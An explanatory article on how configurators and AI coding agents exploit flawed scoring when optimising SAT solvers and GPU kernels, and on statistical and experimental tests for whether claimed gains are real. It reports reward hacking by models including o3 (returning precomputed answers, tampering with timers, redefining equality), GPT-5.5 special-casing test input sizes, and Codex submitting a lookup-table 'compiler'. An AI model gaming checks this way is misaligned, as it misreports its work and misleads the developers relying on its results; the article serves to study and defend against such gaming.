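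Changing the scaffold can help only where the scaffold limits the model's performance. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. They found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games whose rules the agent has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 when it could rewrite its scaffold while playing, compared with 43.3 when it kept the same scaffold and refined its play. The agent adapted to each game separately, so this shows that better scaffolds could be found, but not that a scaffold written for one game would help in another.

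## When do optimisers exploit the scoring instead of improving the algorithm?

Optimisers exploit the scoring when one of their candidates can use a flaw in it and doing so raises the score more than improving the algorithm would. Configurators did this long before language models could write solvers. AI agents can do it in more ways, because they can read the scoring program and write code for one particular test. Papers on agents call this reward hacking, but some also use the term for ordinary overfitting, so the rates they report are hard to compare.

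### The false record for Glucose

In the Glucose case of 2012, the configurator was set only to reduce the solver's runtime on the industrial formulas from that year's SAT Challenge, and it did not check the solver's answers. The researchers learned that their apparent record was false only when they took the settings to Glucose's developers, who then fixed the bug.

Eggensperger and colleagues later reconstructed the case by running SMAC 12 times without checking Glucose's answers. They scored the settings from each run on the test instances in two ways. For the first score, they assumed the solver's answers were correct. For the second, they gave the worst possible PAR-10, 3,000 seconds, to any settings that produced even one wrong answer. Between 5 and 50 minutes into the search, SMAC found settings that improved the first score, while the median of the second rose to 3,000 seconds.

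A median of 3,000 means that at least half of the runs ended up with faulty settings. One mistake was enough for the full penalty, so Glucose need not have got most of the instances wrong. This penalty is harsh, but the SAT Competition's own rule is at least as harsh.

Glucose was a leading solver that many people had tested, mostly with its default settings. A configurator tries thousands of unusual parameter combinations, some of which trigger bugs that nobody has seen before. Configurators have also exposed bugs in mixed-integer solvers this way.

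### Crashes, false clocks and moved goalposts

Careless scoring can reward other faults too. If the program that launches the solver records only the time and doesn't check for crashes, the settings that crash soonest score best. Eggensperger and colleagues also found solvers that reported negative runtimes. One reported a time close to minus infinity, and a configurator that accepts such a figure may never stop running.

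One recommended safeguard is a separate program, called a wrapper, that runs between the configurator and the solver. The wrapper limits and measures the solver's time and memory, checks its answer, and gives crashes and wrong answers the worst score. The configurator can then help developers find bugs, since it tends to lead them to the settings that break their solver.

Users sometimes create the flaw themselves by letting the configurator change the task. Many solvers for optimisation problems stop once they can show that their solution is within, say, 1% of the best possible. If the configurator may raise that tolerance to 10%, runs get faster without any improvement in the algorithm. Eggensperger and colleagues therefore advise users never to tune parameters that affect what counts as solved or how much memory a solver may use. They also advise against tuning the random seed, because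 that would amount to picking the luckiest run.

### Why are wrong answers so often fast?

A solver must rule out every assignment to report correctly that a formula is unsatisfiable. If a bug makes it record a clause that does not follow from the formula, the clause removes part of the search space, possibly including all the solutions. The solver then finishes early because it has less to search.

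Returning a quick wrong answer saves a few milliseconds on an easy formula, but it can save hours on a hard one. PAR-10 scoring adds to the incentive because it counts a timeout as ten times the time limit. With a five-minute limit, replacing a timeout with a quick wrong answer removes nearly 3,000 seconds from the total.

Many bugs presumably make solvers slower, but a configurator discards the settings that trigger them, so the bugs that remain after a search are mostly ones that save time.

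### Making the solver prove its answer

Checking a satisfying assignment is easy, because a program only has to confirm that every clause contains at least one true item. A proof of unsatisfiability is usually a list of new clauses, each of which the checker can confirm with little effort. Take this unsatisfiable formula:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) and (x or z) and (not x or not z)

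A proof needs only two steps:

1. The solver writes the clause (not x). The checker tries making x true, finds that z would have to be both true and false, and accepts the clause.
2. The solver claims a contradiction. With x false, the clauses (x or y) and (x or z) force y and z to be true, which breaks (not y or not z). The checker accepts, and the formula is unsatisfiable.

The checker does not have to search, because the solver has already chosen the steps. Real proofs can have millions of steps, but they are checked in the same way. If a bug had made the solver write a clause that does not follow, the checker would have rejected the proof at that line.

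The checker could also contain bugs. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* for 2026 therefore points entrants to several formally verified checkers, meaning that their developers have used a computer-checked proof to show that the checkers accept only valid proofs. A solver that cannot decide a formula must answer "unknown". Such checks let SATLUTION's agents rewrite a solver freely without anyone having to trust the new code.

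Many other problems have no such checker. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to search for mathematical objects, the user usually supplies the verifier, the program that scores each candidate. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 problems and concluded that the choice of verifier is critical. For example, if a valid solution is a function that never goes below zero, but the verifier checks only 1,000 points, a search could raise its score by finding a function that dips below zero between them.

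A mathematical construction found by an optimiser can be checked more strictly afterwards. For a problem about finite-field Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve found a construction that appeared to work in general. A second AI system then proved that it does, and a third translated the proof into a form the proof checker Lean could verify, so the result no longer depended on how well the original scoring program had tested the construction.

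### GPU kernels, where tests stand in for proofs

Most evidence on agents exploiting the scoring comes from GPU kernels, small programs that run parallel calculations on graphics processors. In KernelBench, a set of 250 problems, a language model is given code that uses the machine-learning library PyTorch and must write a faster replacement. The benchmark runs both versions on random inputs and measures the speedup. A kernel passes if its outputs match the original's on those inputs, which is much weaker evidence of correctness than a proof.

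In February 2025, Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search. Sakana claimed that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code used memory. Outside analysts failed to confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana admitted its system had avoided the correctness check in some cases.

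*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a similar memory fault in KernelBench itself. The benchmark ran the reference program just before the candidate, and the candidate's output could end up in the same memory. A kernel that calculated only part of the result could then pass, because the rest of the correct answer was still there from the previous run. The paper's fix was to run the candidate first. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the benchmark, reports kernels that did nothing and relied on leftover memory, as well as models that wrote a custom kernel and never called it.

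Other exploits falsify the measured time but leave the output correct, so a proof of correctness would not catch them. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark, reports that agents moved work to places where the timer did not record it. Because the benchmark times the same calculation repeatedly, some agents also saved the first result and returned it again. In response, the developers changed the memory addresses on every repetition and had a language model inspect the code.

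### How often do agents do this?

Srikanth and colleagues measured how often the scoring was exploited with AIDE², the system that rewrites its own research agent. They paired KernelBench kernels with programs for training small neural networks, in 38 combinations. Each agent spent 20 steps making the kernel faster in isolation, and the researchers then put the resulting kernel into the training program. They counted a hack if the kernel had looked more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup.

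| Agent | Hacking rate | Combinations (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% | 21 |
| Version 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Version 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-designed agent | 39% | 15 |

The rate fell although the system had never selected for a lower rate. Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which rewrites were responsible. Whenever version 85 requests code, it includes an instruction that hidden data will decide the score and that robust solutions are better, and this instruction may be responsible. The drop from 21 to 12 is fairly convincing, but the lead over the human-designed agent is less so, at only three combinations.

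The definition probably also counts some legitimate kernels as hacks. If a kernel accounts for 10% of the training time and an agent doubles its speed, training as a whole gets only about 5% faster. If the researchers timed the whole training program, they would count this useful kernel as a hack. The comparison between agents is therefore more informative than the rates.

An earlier study from the same company, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, found higher rates with three models from late 2025. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes the full results. In 73.8% of kernel optimisations, the kernel became faster in isolation, but the training program did not speed up or failed to run. Some of these kernels worked only for a few input sizes, and others switched off a calculation that training needs.

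The same study reports a rate of 46.8% on ten AtCoder heuristic problems, but there the agents merely overfitted, doing better on a limited set of public test cases without doing better on the full set.

On the kernel tasks, longer searches widened the gap between the share of apparent successes and the share of real ones, from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. The researchers suggest that agents find most of the real improvements early, after which the search increasingly picks up false ones. Selection bias has a similar effect, but an exploit can raise a score far more than a lucky run can, so once a search finds an exploit, real improvements may never score as high.

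Zhao and colleagues also asked the agents to review their own progress for signs of hacking. With a review after 15% of steps, the hacking rate on kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps brought no improvement, so the drop looks more like noise than a dependable remedy. Reviewing after every new record reduced the rate to 59.1% on kernel tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the AtCoder problems.

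### Agents that read the scoring code

An agent can often read the scoring program's code, whereas a configurator receives only the score. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measured how often OpenAI's model o3 tried to cheat on two sets of tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports attempts in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common (about 30% of runs or more) on RE-Bench, which consists of research-engineering tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

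METR's leading explanation is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to exploit and may also have given o3 the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and METR used different scaffolds for the two sets of tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the code.

In two runs, o3 exploited the scoring in ways that no parameter of a SAT solver could. In one, o3 was asked to write a fast kernel and submitted a program that found the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the work seemed to take almost no time. In the other, o3 redefined equality between results so that the comparison always succeeded.

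The model also seemed able to recognise that this was not what the user wanted. METR asked it ten times whether the plan behind the first kernel followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered "yes". On the task where METR told o3 not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference, and most runs still contained a plan to cheat. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, had the same outcome. Its author suspected that the model had misunderstood the task and added a sentence saying that it must train its own model and not copy the one provided, but it still copied the provided one.

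These results make it less likely that a reminder in the prompt fully explains the improvement in AIDE², although the models and tasks were different. METR's rates may also be too low, because its two detection methods, checking unusually high scores and having a language model read the transcripts, each missed cases that the other found.

Later work shows that o3 is not the only model to exploit the scoring. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking on programming problems by the widely used coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic. On GSO, a benchmark for speeding up real software, Shetty and Jain (2025) saw leading models tamper with the evaluation, fit their code to the test inputs, and remove features to make a program look faster.

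### Code written for one test

Agents can also write programs that detect a test and treat it differently from every other input. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was asked to speed up ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. All of KernelBench's test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the correct output is the same as the input. When the input had exactly the dimensions used in the test, GPT-5.5's program returned it untouched, for a measured speedup of 374 times. For any other dimensions, it ran a genuine kernel.

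The program would have run the genuine kernel on inputs of other sizes, so testing those would not have exposed the trick. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the sizes the same and multiplied the values by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The shortcut failed on negative inputs.

GPT-5.5 had no feedback from the scoring, since each model wrote five separate answers per problem without seeing any results. Its information about the test inputs came from the prompt, which contained the code that generates them. The model could copy two exact dimensions that a blind search over programs would have had to find by chance. When the researchers regenerated the few surviving hacks without this information in the prompt, the exploits disappeared.

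Across seven models, the new inputs exposed at least one faulty kernel on 35 of the 250 problems. Some of these kernels contained a common programming mistake rather than a trick. They calculated a variance with a formula that is adequate for small numbers but loses accuracy when the values are scaled up or down.

Exploits also explain only a small part of the gap between the measured and real speedups. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the usual rules, but only 0.88 times under the stricter ones. Most of the drop came from letting PyTorch use a fast calculation mode that modern graphics processors offer and that the standard benchmark leaves off. Some kernels had looked fast only because they used this mode. Using it is legitimate, but PyTorch users can get the same benefit by changing one setting.

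Some gains were real. GPT-5.5 made another operation, GELU, 8.5 times faster by combining seven steps into one, and that kernel passed every test.

*SpecBench*, by Zhao and colleagues, reports a more extreme example of special-casing. Agents had to write complete programs, such as a database or a C compiler, using visible tests of individual features. On the compiler task, Codex ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

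The same search had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the search method compared programs only by their scores on the visible tests, so it chose the table, which scored higher.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare in *SpecBench*. Far more often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts did not share the information that combined queries need. Zhao and colleagues include both problems in their "reward hacking gap", although the database's failure is closer to incomplete work than to a deliberate exploit.

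### What agents may remember

Unlike a configurator, which starts with no information about a benchmark, a language model has probably been trained on material about it, because solver code, competition results and papers on well-known instances have been public for decades. The exploits above do not show how much this training matters. GPT-5.5 found the test dimensions in its prompt, and Codex obtained the answers by running another compiler, so neither needed information about the benchmark from training.

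Recalling a known technique, unlike recalling an answer, can improve the algorithm. If an agent adds a known simplification method to a weak solver, the solver also becomes faster on new instances, and users benefit as much as if the agent had invented the method. But it would be a mistake to call the result a discovery. The risk of this mistake is greatest for systems that start from a simple solver, as AutoSAT does.

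Memorised answers are less useful when the solver has to justify them. A model might have memorised from a paper that a formula is unsatisfiable, but the solver still has to produce a proof. A model also seems very unlikely to have memorised a satisfying assignment for tens of thousands of variables. It could more plausibly have memorised which settings suit a family of formulas, or that a group of formulas encodes a pigeonhole problem. A few lines of code that use such a fact can make the solver much faster.

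Holding out some instances doesn't remove this advantage if all the instances come from an old public benchmark, as they did when Bertran, Roth and Wu split public test sets in half. None of the experiments on KernelBench, RE-Bench or *SpecBench* separates recall from ordinary skill, and the size of the effect is unknown for solvers.

### What a proof checker cannot catch

A proof checker establishes that a solver's answer is right for one formula, but it cannot show how the solver arrived at that answer or whether the same code would work on another formula.

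The simplest exploit is to store the answers. An assignment for 69,000 variables, the average in one family of software-verification formulas, takes about 9 kilobytes. Solutions to 200 such formulas would fit in less than 2 megabytes, and all would pass the check. Proofs of unsatisfiability are often much longer, but a program could instead store the settings that work best for each known formula, then use them to solve it and produce a valid proof. Checking answers and proofs can't detect either method, so competitions have to use other measures, such as new instances, published source code and, at SMT-COMP, scrambled files.

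Code can also fit known instances without storing data about individual ones. The specialist solvers by Green and colleagues each suit only one family of instances, but their answers pass the checks, so the checks would not detect a paper that presented such code as a better general-purpose solver.

Occasionally the problem itself is flawed. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench problems whose correct output is zero for every input. A program that returns zeros without calculating anything can appear 30 to 200 times faster than PyTorch. No test or proof of correctness could reject such a program, so the researchers removed the problems from the benchmark.

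## How can one test whether an agent's improvement is real?

The strongest single test is to freeze the new program and compare it with the old one on instances created afterwards. But such instances are scarce, and the result doesn't show where a gain came from, so it makes sense to run easier checks first.

Suppose an agent has spent several weeks rewriting a SAT solver. Its best version solves 13 more of 400 competition instances than the original, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. The agent saw its scores on those 400 instances throughout the search. A developer who wants to know whether to believe the 13 could take these steps:

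1. Freeze the code and record how many versions the agent scored.
2. Check every answer with an independent program.
3. Rerun both solvers with new random seeds and with the variables and clauses reordered.
4. Compare them on whole instance families that the agent never used.
5. Compare them on instances created after the freeze.
6. Repeat the comparison on a second machine.
7. Remove each of the agent's changes in turn to see which ones produce the gain.

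### Freeze the code and check the answers

Freezing means choosing one version before running any of the later tests. If the developer tries ten versions on new instances and reports the best, those instances become part of the search. It also helps to decide early on a rule for choosing test instances. On 17 March, the SAT Competition published the script that selects its 2026 instances, a month before the deadline for submitting new ones.

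The number of versions an agent has tried matters for judging the original score, and the agent can log it automatically. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an agent that develops control programs for spacecraft. One log lists its successful experiments, and another lists every proposal, including invalid and failed ones. Before each experiment, the agent must write down what result would count as a failure.

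The developer then checks the frozen solver's assignments and proofs. Yu and colleagues report that during SATLUTION's search, four versions of the solver failed checks on their answers or proofs, and 11 crashed on some of the 400 instances. If a checker rejects one answer, the developer can't just subtract that instance from the total, because the same bug may have sped up other runs whose answers happened to be right. Fixing the bug creates a new version, which has to start again at step 1.

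One can also read the code to check whether it relies on information it would not have when a user runs it. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) had coding agents redesign systems that navigate buildings, answer questions about them and control robot arms. One high-scoring navigation design tracked its progress using information from the evaluator, so the researchers did not count it as a usable improvement.

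### Is a lead of 13 large?

As with SATLUTION's lead, which was also 13, the answer depends on how many instances only one of the two solvers solved. If the solvers are equally good and the instances are independent, the standard error of the lead is the square root of that number:

| | Many differences | Few differences |
|---|---|---|
| Solved only by the new solver | 30 | 19 |
| Solved only by the old solver | 17 | 6 |
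| Lead | 13 | 13 |
| Standard error | √47 ≈ 6.9 | √25 = 5 |
| Lead in standard errors | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Chance of a lead this large, either way, between equal solvers | about 6% | about 1% |

In a presentation on testing mixed-integer solvers, Berthold (2019) recommends McNemar's test for yes-or-no results, such as whether a solver finished. For runtimes, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes into account how much faster one solver was on each instance.

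Both percentages assume that the developer chose the new solver without looking at these instances, which isn't true here. If the agent had scored 70 independent versions, all exactly as good as the original, the chance that at least one would lead by 1.9 standard errors would be nearly 90%, and the chance of a lead of 2.6 would still be more than a quarter. Versions that share most of their code would produce fewer lucky leads, but even the better result in the table needs to be confirmed on new instances. The developer tests only the frozen version on those, so the number of versions the agent tried no longer affects the chance of a lucky lead.

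### When the wins come from one family

The test also treats every instance as independent, although solvers often succeed or fail on a whole family. *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs* (Biere and Heule, 2019) mentions a family from the 2016 SAT Competition with instances at several depths, seven of which remained unsolved. One new idea that suits this family might let a solver gain all seven instances at once.

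A simple correction is to count by family. For each family f, let d_f be the number of instances solved only by the new solver minus the number solved only by the old one. The lead in standard errors is then roughly

$$z = \frac{\sum_f d_f}{\sqrt{\sum_f d_f^2}}.$$

If no family has more than one instance on which the solvers differ, this gives the same result as before. Here is what happens to the 19 wins and 6 losses when some of the wins share a family:

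| Where the wins and losses fall | Sum of squares | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 families with one win or loss each | 25 | 2.6 |
| 8 families with two wins each, 9 with one win or loss | 41 | 2.0 |
| 1 family with twelve wins, 13 with one win or loss | 157 | 1.0 |

The formula is unreliable when one family dominates, as in the last row, but a direct calculation gives a similar result. If each family were equally likely to favour either solver, the new solver would lead by 13 or more a quarter of the time.

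In that case, the developer should report that the new solver solved 12 more instances of one named family and one more of everything else (7 against 6), because "13 more out of 400" would wrongly suggest a general improvement. The gain may be very useful to someone who needs to solve that kind of formula. The next test should use new instances from that family.

### Reorder the formulas

Renaming a formula's variables or reordering its clauses doesn't change its meaning, but it can make a solver search very differently. *Statistical Regimes and Runtime Prediction* (Hurley and O'Sullivan, 2015) ran the top three solvers in one category of the 2014 SAT Competition 100 times on each of that category's 300 industrial instances, shuffling the instances differently each time. One solver finished a particular formula in 3 seconds on its best run and hit the one-hour time limit on others.

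| Solver | Solved in the competition | Average over 100 shuffled runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingeling | 231 | 166 | 3.6 |
| SWDiA5BY | 228 | 171 | 2.6 |
| Riss BlackBox | 226 | 159 | 3.3 |

The averages are lower than the competition results partly because the reruns had a shorter time limit. Hurley and O'Sullivan conclude that the three solvers could have finished in any order. That slightly overstates what their reruns show, because SWDiA5BY's lead over Riss BlackBox is almost three times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. But in the competition, first and third place were only five instances apart, and luck could easily account for that gap.

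The total number of instances solved varies much less than the individual runtimes. If p_i is the chance of solving instance i in time, the variance of the total is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i). For 300 instances, the variance is at most 75, which gives a standard deviation of 8.7. The actual standard deviation is about 3 because a solver solves most instances either every time or never.

*Statistical Methodology for Comparison of SAT Solvers* (Nikolić, 2010) reports a wider range for four versions of MiniSat. With 50 runs per formula, one version solved between 111 and 161 of 292 industrial instances. These are probably the totals for the unluckiest and luckiest shuffle of every formula, since whole runs would be unlikely to differ that much if their standard deviation were 3. In three comparisons between two solvers, a random choice of shuffles had a 6% to 26% chance of reversing their ranking.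 The estimated difference between solvers stabilized after 10 to 15 shuffles per formula.

Biere and Heule looked at how different kinds of reordering affect seven solvers. Their program can move clauses or variables by a limited distance, so that the new order stays close to the original. It gives the item at position i of n the sorting key

$$i + w\,n\,d_i,$$

where d_i is a random number between 0 and 1. With w = 0.1, an item can overtake only those within a tenth of the list. Moving just the clauses this far let one solver, Glucose 4.1, solve 10 more of 350 instances than it had with the original files. A paper could easily have presented such a gain as a successful new technique.

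But the ranking of the seven solvers changed little. The best solver on the 2017 competition instances stayed first in all 20 versions of the set, though it had originally led by 24 instances, much more than 13. Biere and Heule suggest running the old solver on several reordered copies and showing that the new one beats it every time. This test gets harder to pass with every added copy, since the old solver's best of 15 runs would beat its own average by about 5 instances through luck alone. Comparing the two solvers' averages avoids this problem.

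Mixed-integer solvers vary in the same way. Berthold ran the commercial solver Xpress on ten permutations of each of 240 problems. Runtime varied by more than a factor of 2 on 118 problems and by more than a factor of 10 on 30. In the most extreme case, one permutation took 0.02 seconds and another timed out. Over the whole set, the best and worst permutations still differed by 4%. Gurobi, which makes a competing solver, tells users not to draw conclusions from one run per alternative, and to repeat runs with different seeds when they have few instances.

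Recent SMT solvers such as cvc5 are still sensitive to order. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran two of them on 60,000 reordered queries. Results on harder queries tended to vary more, and hard instances also decide competitions.

In the imagined case, the developer could run both solvers on 15 reordered copies of all 400 instances, with a new seed each time. If each solver's total has a standard deviation of 3, the average lead has a standard error of about 1.1. If the average lead is 9 instances, the new solver is clearly better on these 400 formulas, and about 4 instances of the original 13-instance lead came from luck or from a fit to the original order.

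The reruns provide weaker evidence about other formulas. With 30 wins and 17 losses, the variance of the lead was 47, of which only about 18 came from run-to-run variation. Fifteen runs remove nearly all of that 18, but the standard error for new formulas from the same sources falls only from 6.9 to about 5.5. A lead of 9 is 1.6 times the lower standard error.

Both solvers need to be tested on the same reordered copies, because reordering can destroy useful information. The original order of the variables often reflects the structure of the problem, and some solvers use it for their first decisions. Swapping "true" and "false" for randomly chosen variables would have hurt the tuned version of Spear, which always tried "false" first. Users whose formulas keep their original form would still benefit from that setting.

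A bigger drop for the new solver therefore suggests that it relies on the order of the files, but not necessarily that it is overfitted. Biere and Heule found that reordering made solvers lose, on average, about 4 of the 299 industrial instances from 2016, but only 2 of the 350 from 2017. They suggest that developers may have overfitted to the 2016 instances, which were public when they prepared their 2017 solvers. But the 200 specially constructed instances from 2016 were just as public, and reordering them caused no average loss.

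Reordering also fails to expose some kinds of special-casing. A program that identifies a known formula by its number of variables and clauses would still recognise the reordered copies, although one that relies on the file's checksum would not.

### Withhold whole families

A random split usually puts instances from the same family in both the training and test sets, so it tests only whether the solver works on new instances from families already used in the search. A developer can test for a more general improvement by setting aside entire families before the search begins.

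Even the easier kind of split can expose a bad change. Zhou and colleagues tested the agents' designs on episodes from the same benchmarks that the search had not used. All three designs for a navigation system called MapGPT still showed improvements of 5.1 to 6.6 percentage points. A design for another system, SmartWay, had gained 4 points during the search but did 9 points worse than the original on the new episodes.

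The agent in the imagined case has already used all 400 instances. The developer could look in older competitions for families missing from the set, though the language model's training data may have included information about them. The developer could also repeat the search with some families left out. That tests whether the agent's method produces general improvements, but not whether this particular solver is one, and it takes as much computation as the first search.

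If the users will only solve formulas from the same families, the developer can skip this step and should instead withhold some of the users' own instances.

A withheld family becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. If the solver fails on it and the developer asks the agent to try again, the next version depends partly on that result. Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, which is why *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* counts the possible histories of such answers. Replacing a family is harder than replacing a seed. Berthold and his colleagues change their test seeds and permutations after each Xpress release, which limits gradual fitting to particular runs but not to the problems themselves.

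### Create new instances

Instances made after the freeze can't have influenced the code, and the model can't have seen them in training. The easiest to make are random formulas with a hidden solution. Balyo and Chrpa (2018), in *Using Algorithm Configuration Tools to Generate Hard SAT Benchmarks*, describe a generator that organisers used in three competitions from 2015 to 2017:

1. Choose a random assignment of true and false to all the variables. This is the hidden solution.
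2. Write a random clause with three items and count how many of them the hidden solution makes true.
3. Discard the clause if the count is zero. Otherwise keep it with probability p₁, p₂ or p₃, depending on the count.
4. Repeat until the formula has r clauses per variable.

Balyo and Chrpa used the configurator SMAC to find values of the generator's settings p₁, p₂, p₃ and r that make small formulas as hard as possible. The results depended heavily on which solver they tuned against. ProbSAT, a local-search solver, solved 2 of 410 formulas from the generator tuned against it, while Glucose solved all 410. On ordinary random formulas, ProbSAT solved all 410 and Glucose solved 284. The developer should therefore choose the settings before running the new solver, preferably by tuning against several solvers.

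Filtering can cause a similar bias. To get satisfiable random formulas without a hidden solution, organisers usually run a local-search solver and discard the formulas it can't solve. The remaining ones favour local-search solvers.

Random formulas are also a poor substitute for industrial ones, and formulas with a hidden solution cannot test how well a solver proves that no solution exists. Some of the queries in the study by Evans and colleagues came from tools that analyse real programs. Running such a tool on software written after the freeze would produce new, realistic SAT formulas too, if the tool can output them. These would probably resemble the tool's earlier output and so still belong to a known family. New submissions to the next SAT Competition offer more variety, but the developer has to wait for them, and many will also belong to known families.

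Confirming a small gain requires a large test set. Suppose the new solver solves 13 more instances in every 400 than the old one, and the two differ on 47 in every 400. On 100 new instances, the expected lead is about 3, with a standard error of 3.4. A test set of that size can reveal a severe drop in performance, but it cannot confirm a gain of 3%. The expected lead reaches two standard errors at about 450 independent instances, or about 240 if the solvers differ on only 25 in every 400. Even then, the measured lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time.

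### Change the machine

Both solvers have to run on the second machine, because hardware affects their scores. On the machines used to test SATLUTION, the 2025 competition winner led the runner-up by three instances instead of six.

Biere and Heule saw larger changes when they repeated part of the 2017 competition on their own cluster, which was slightly slower and had less memory per run. The best of their seven solvers again solved 208 instances, but the weakest dropped from 174 to 165, so the gap between them grew from 34 to 43. The PAR-2 ranking stayed the same. A change of 9 instances could erase most of a lead of 13 or nearly double it.

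If the new solver is ahead on only one of two machines, the developer should report both results and look at memory use first. Users with that type of machine still get the gain.

### Remove the changes one at a time

A gain is more believable when we can explain what caused it than when we have only a score. An agent's final version may contain dozens of edits, some of which do nothing. Zhou and colleagues tested edits by adding each one alone to the original system. For two of the MapGPT designs, one edit produced most or all of the gain. It made the system tolerate small errors in measured height and added 5.2 to 5.7 percentage points, while the effects of the other edits ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.3. Two search methods had found this edit independently, and one version of it also helped real robots.

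Results for SAT solvers are harder to interpret. Fleury and Kaufmann (2024), in *Life span of SAT techniques*, switched off techniques in the solver CaDiCaL, using instances from 15 years of competitions. One of them, vivification, shortens clauses by testing which of their items are unnecessary. Here are the numbers of instances solved, out of 400, for two of the years:

| Version of CaDiCaL | 2019 | 2020 |
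|---|---|---|
| All three techniques on | 247 | 229 |
| Without vivification | 234 | 236 |
| Without on-the-fly shortening of clauses | 235 | 233 |
| Without extra elimination of variables | 243 | 236 |
| Without all three | 243 | 230 |

On the 2019 set, CaDiCaL appears to solve 13 more instances with vivification than without it, the same gain as in the imagined case. On the 2020 set, it seems to solve 7 fewer. Over all 15 sets, it solved 12 fewer in total with vivification.

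The individual effects also don't sum to the combined effect. In 2019, removing each technique alone loses a total of 29 instances across the three tests, but removing all three together loses only 4. Fleury and Kaufmann conclude that the techniques influence each other too much for this kind of test. Luck could also explain the results, since they report only one total per version. If the full version was lucky in 2019 and unlucky in 2020, every comparison with it would be off in the same direction within each year.

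Testing the removal of an edit therefore requires repeated runs. With 15 reordered copies of each instance, the effect of an edit that lets the solver solve 3 more instances would be nearly three standard errors. One pass through 400 instances takes 556 processor hours if every run hits the time limit, so testing ten edits could take 83,000 hours, compared with about 90,000 for SATLUTION's whole search. The developer can avoid most of this computation by first removing edits in groups and by rerunning only the instances that at least one of the solvers found difficult. Choosing those instances by the old solver's results alone would bias the comparison, and Berthold warns strongly against it.

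The agent's last edits are good candidates for removal. *Rehearse* (2026) reports that in one set of optimisation runs, 70% of agents' changes improved the score in the first two rounds, but only 43% did from the sixth round on. The average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. For a solver that finishes 300 instances, 0.3% is about one instance, which is well within the noise of a single run.

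Asking the agent to remove its own unnecessary code takes less work but is less thorough. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested this on patches for ordinary software, counting an edit as unnecessary if the task's tests still passed without it. On average, 11% of the pieces of code in a patch were unnecessary, and most of those changed what the program did. Agents that reviewed their own patches found 36% of the unnecessary pieces, but about a third of what they flagged was needed. Removing pieces automatically, using only the tests the agent could see, caught 67% of the unnecessary pieces, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task. A trimmed solver is also a new version, so the developer has to check its answers and compare it with the original again, preferably on instances that none of the earlier steps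 used.
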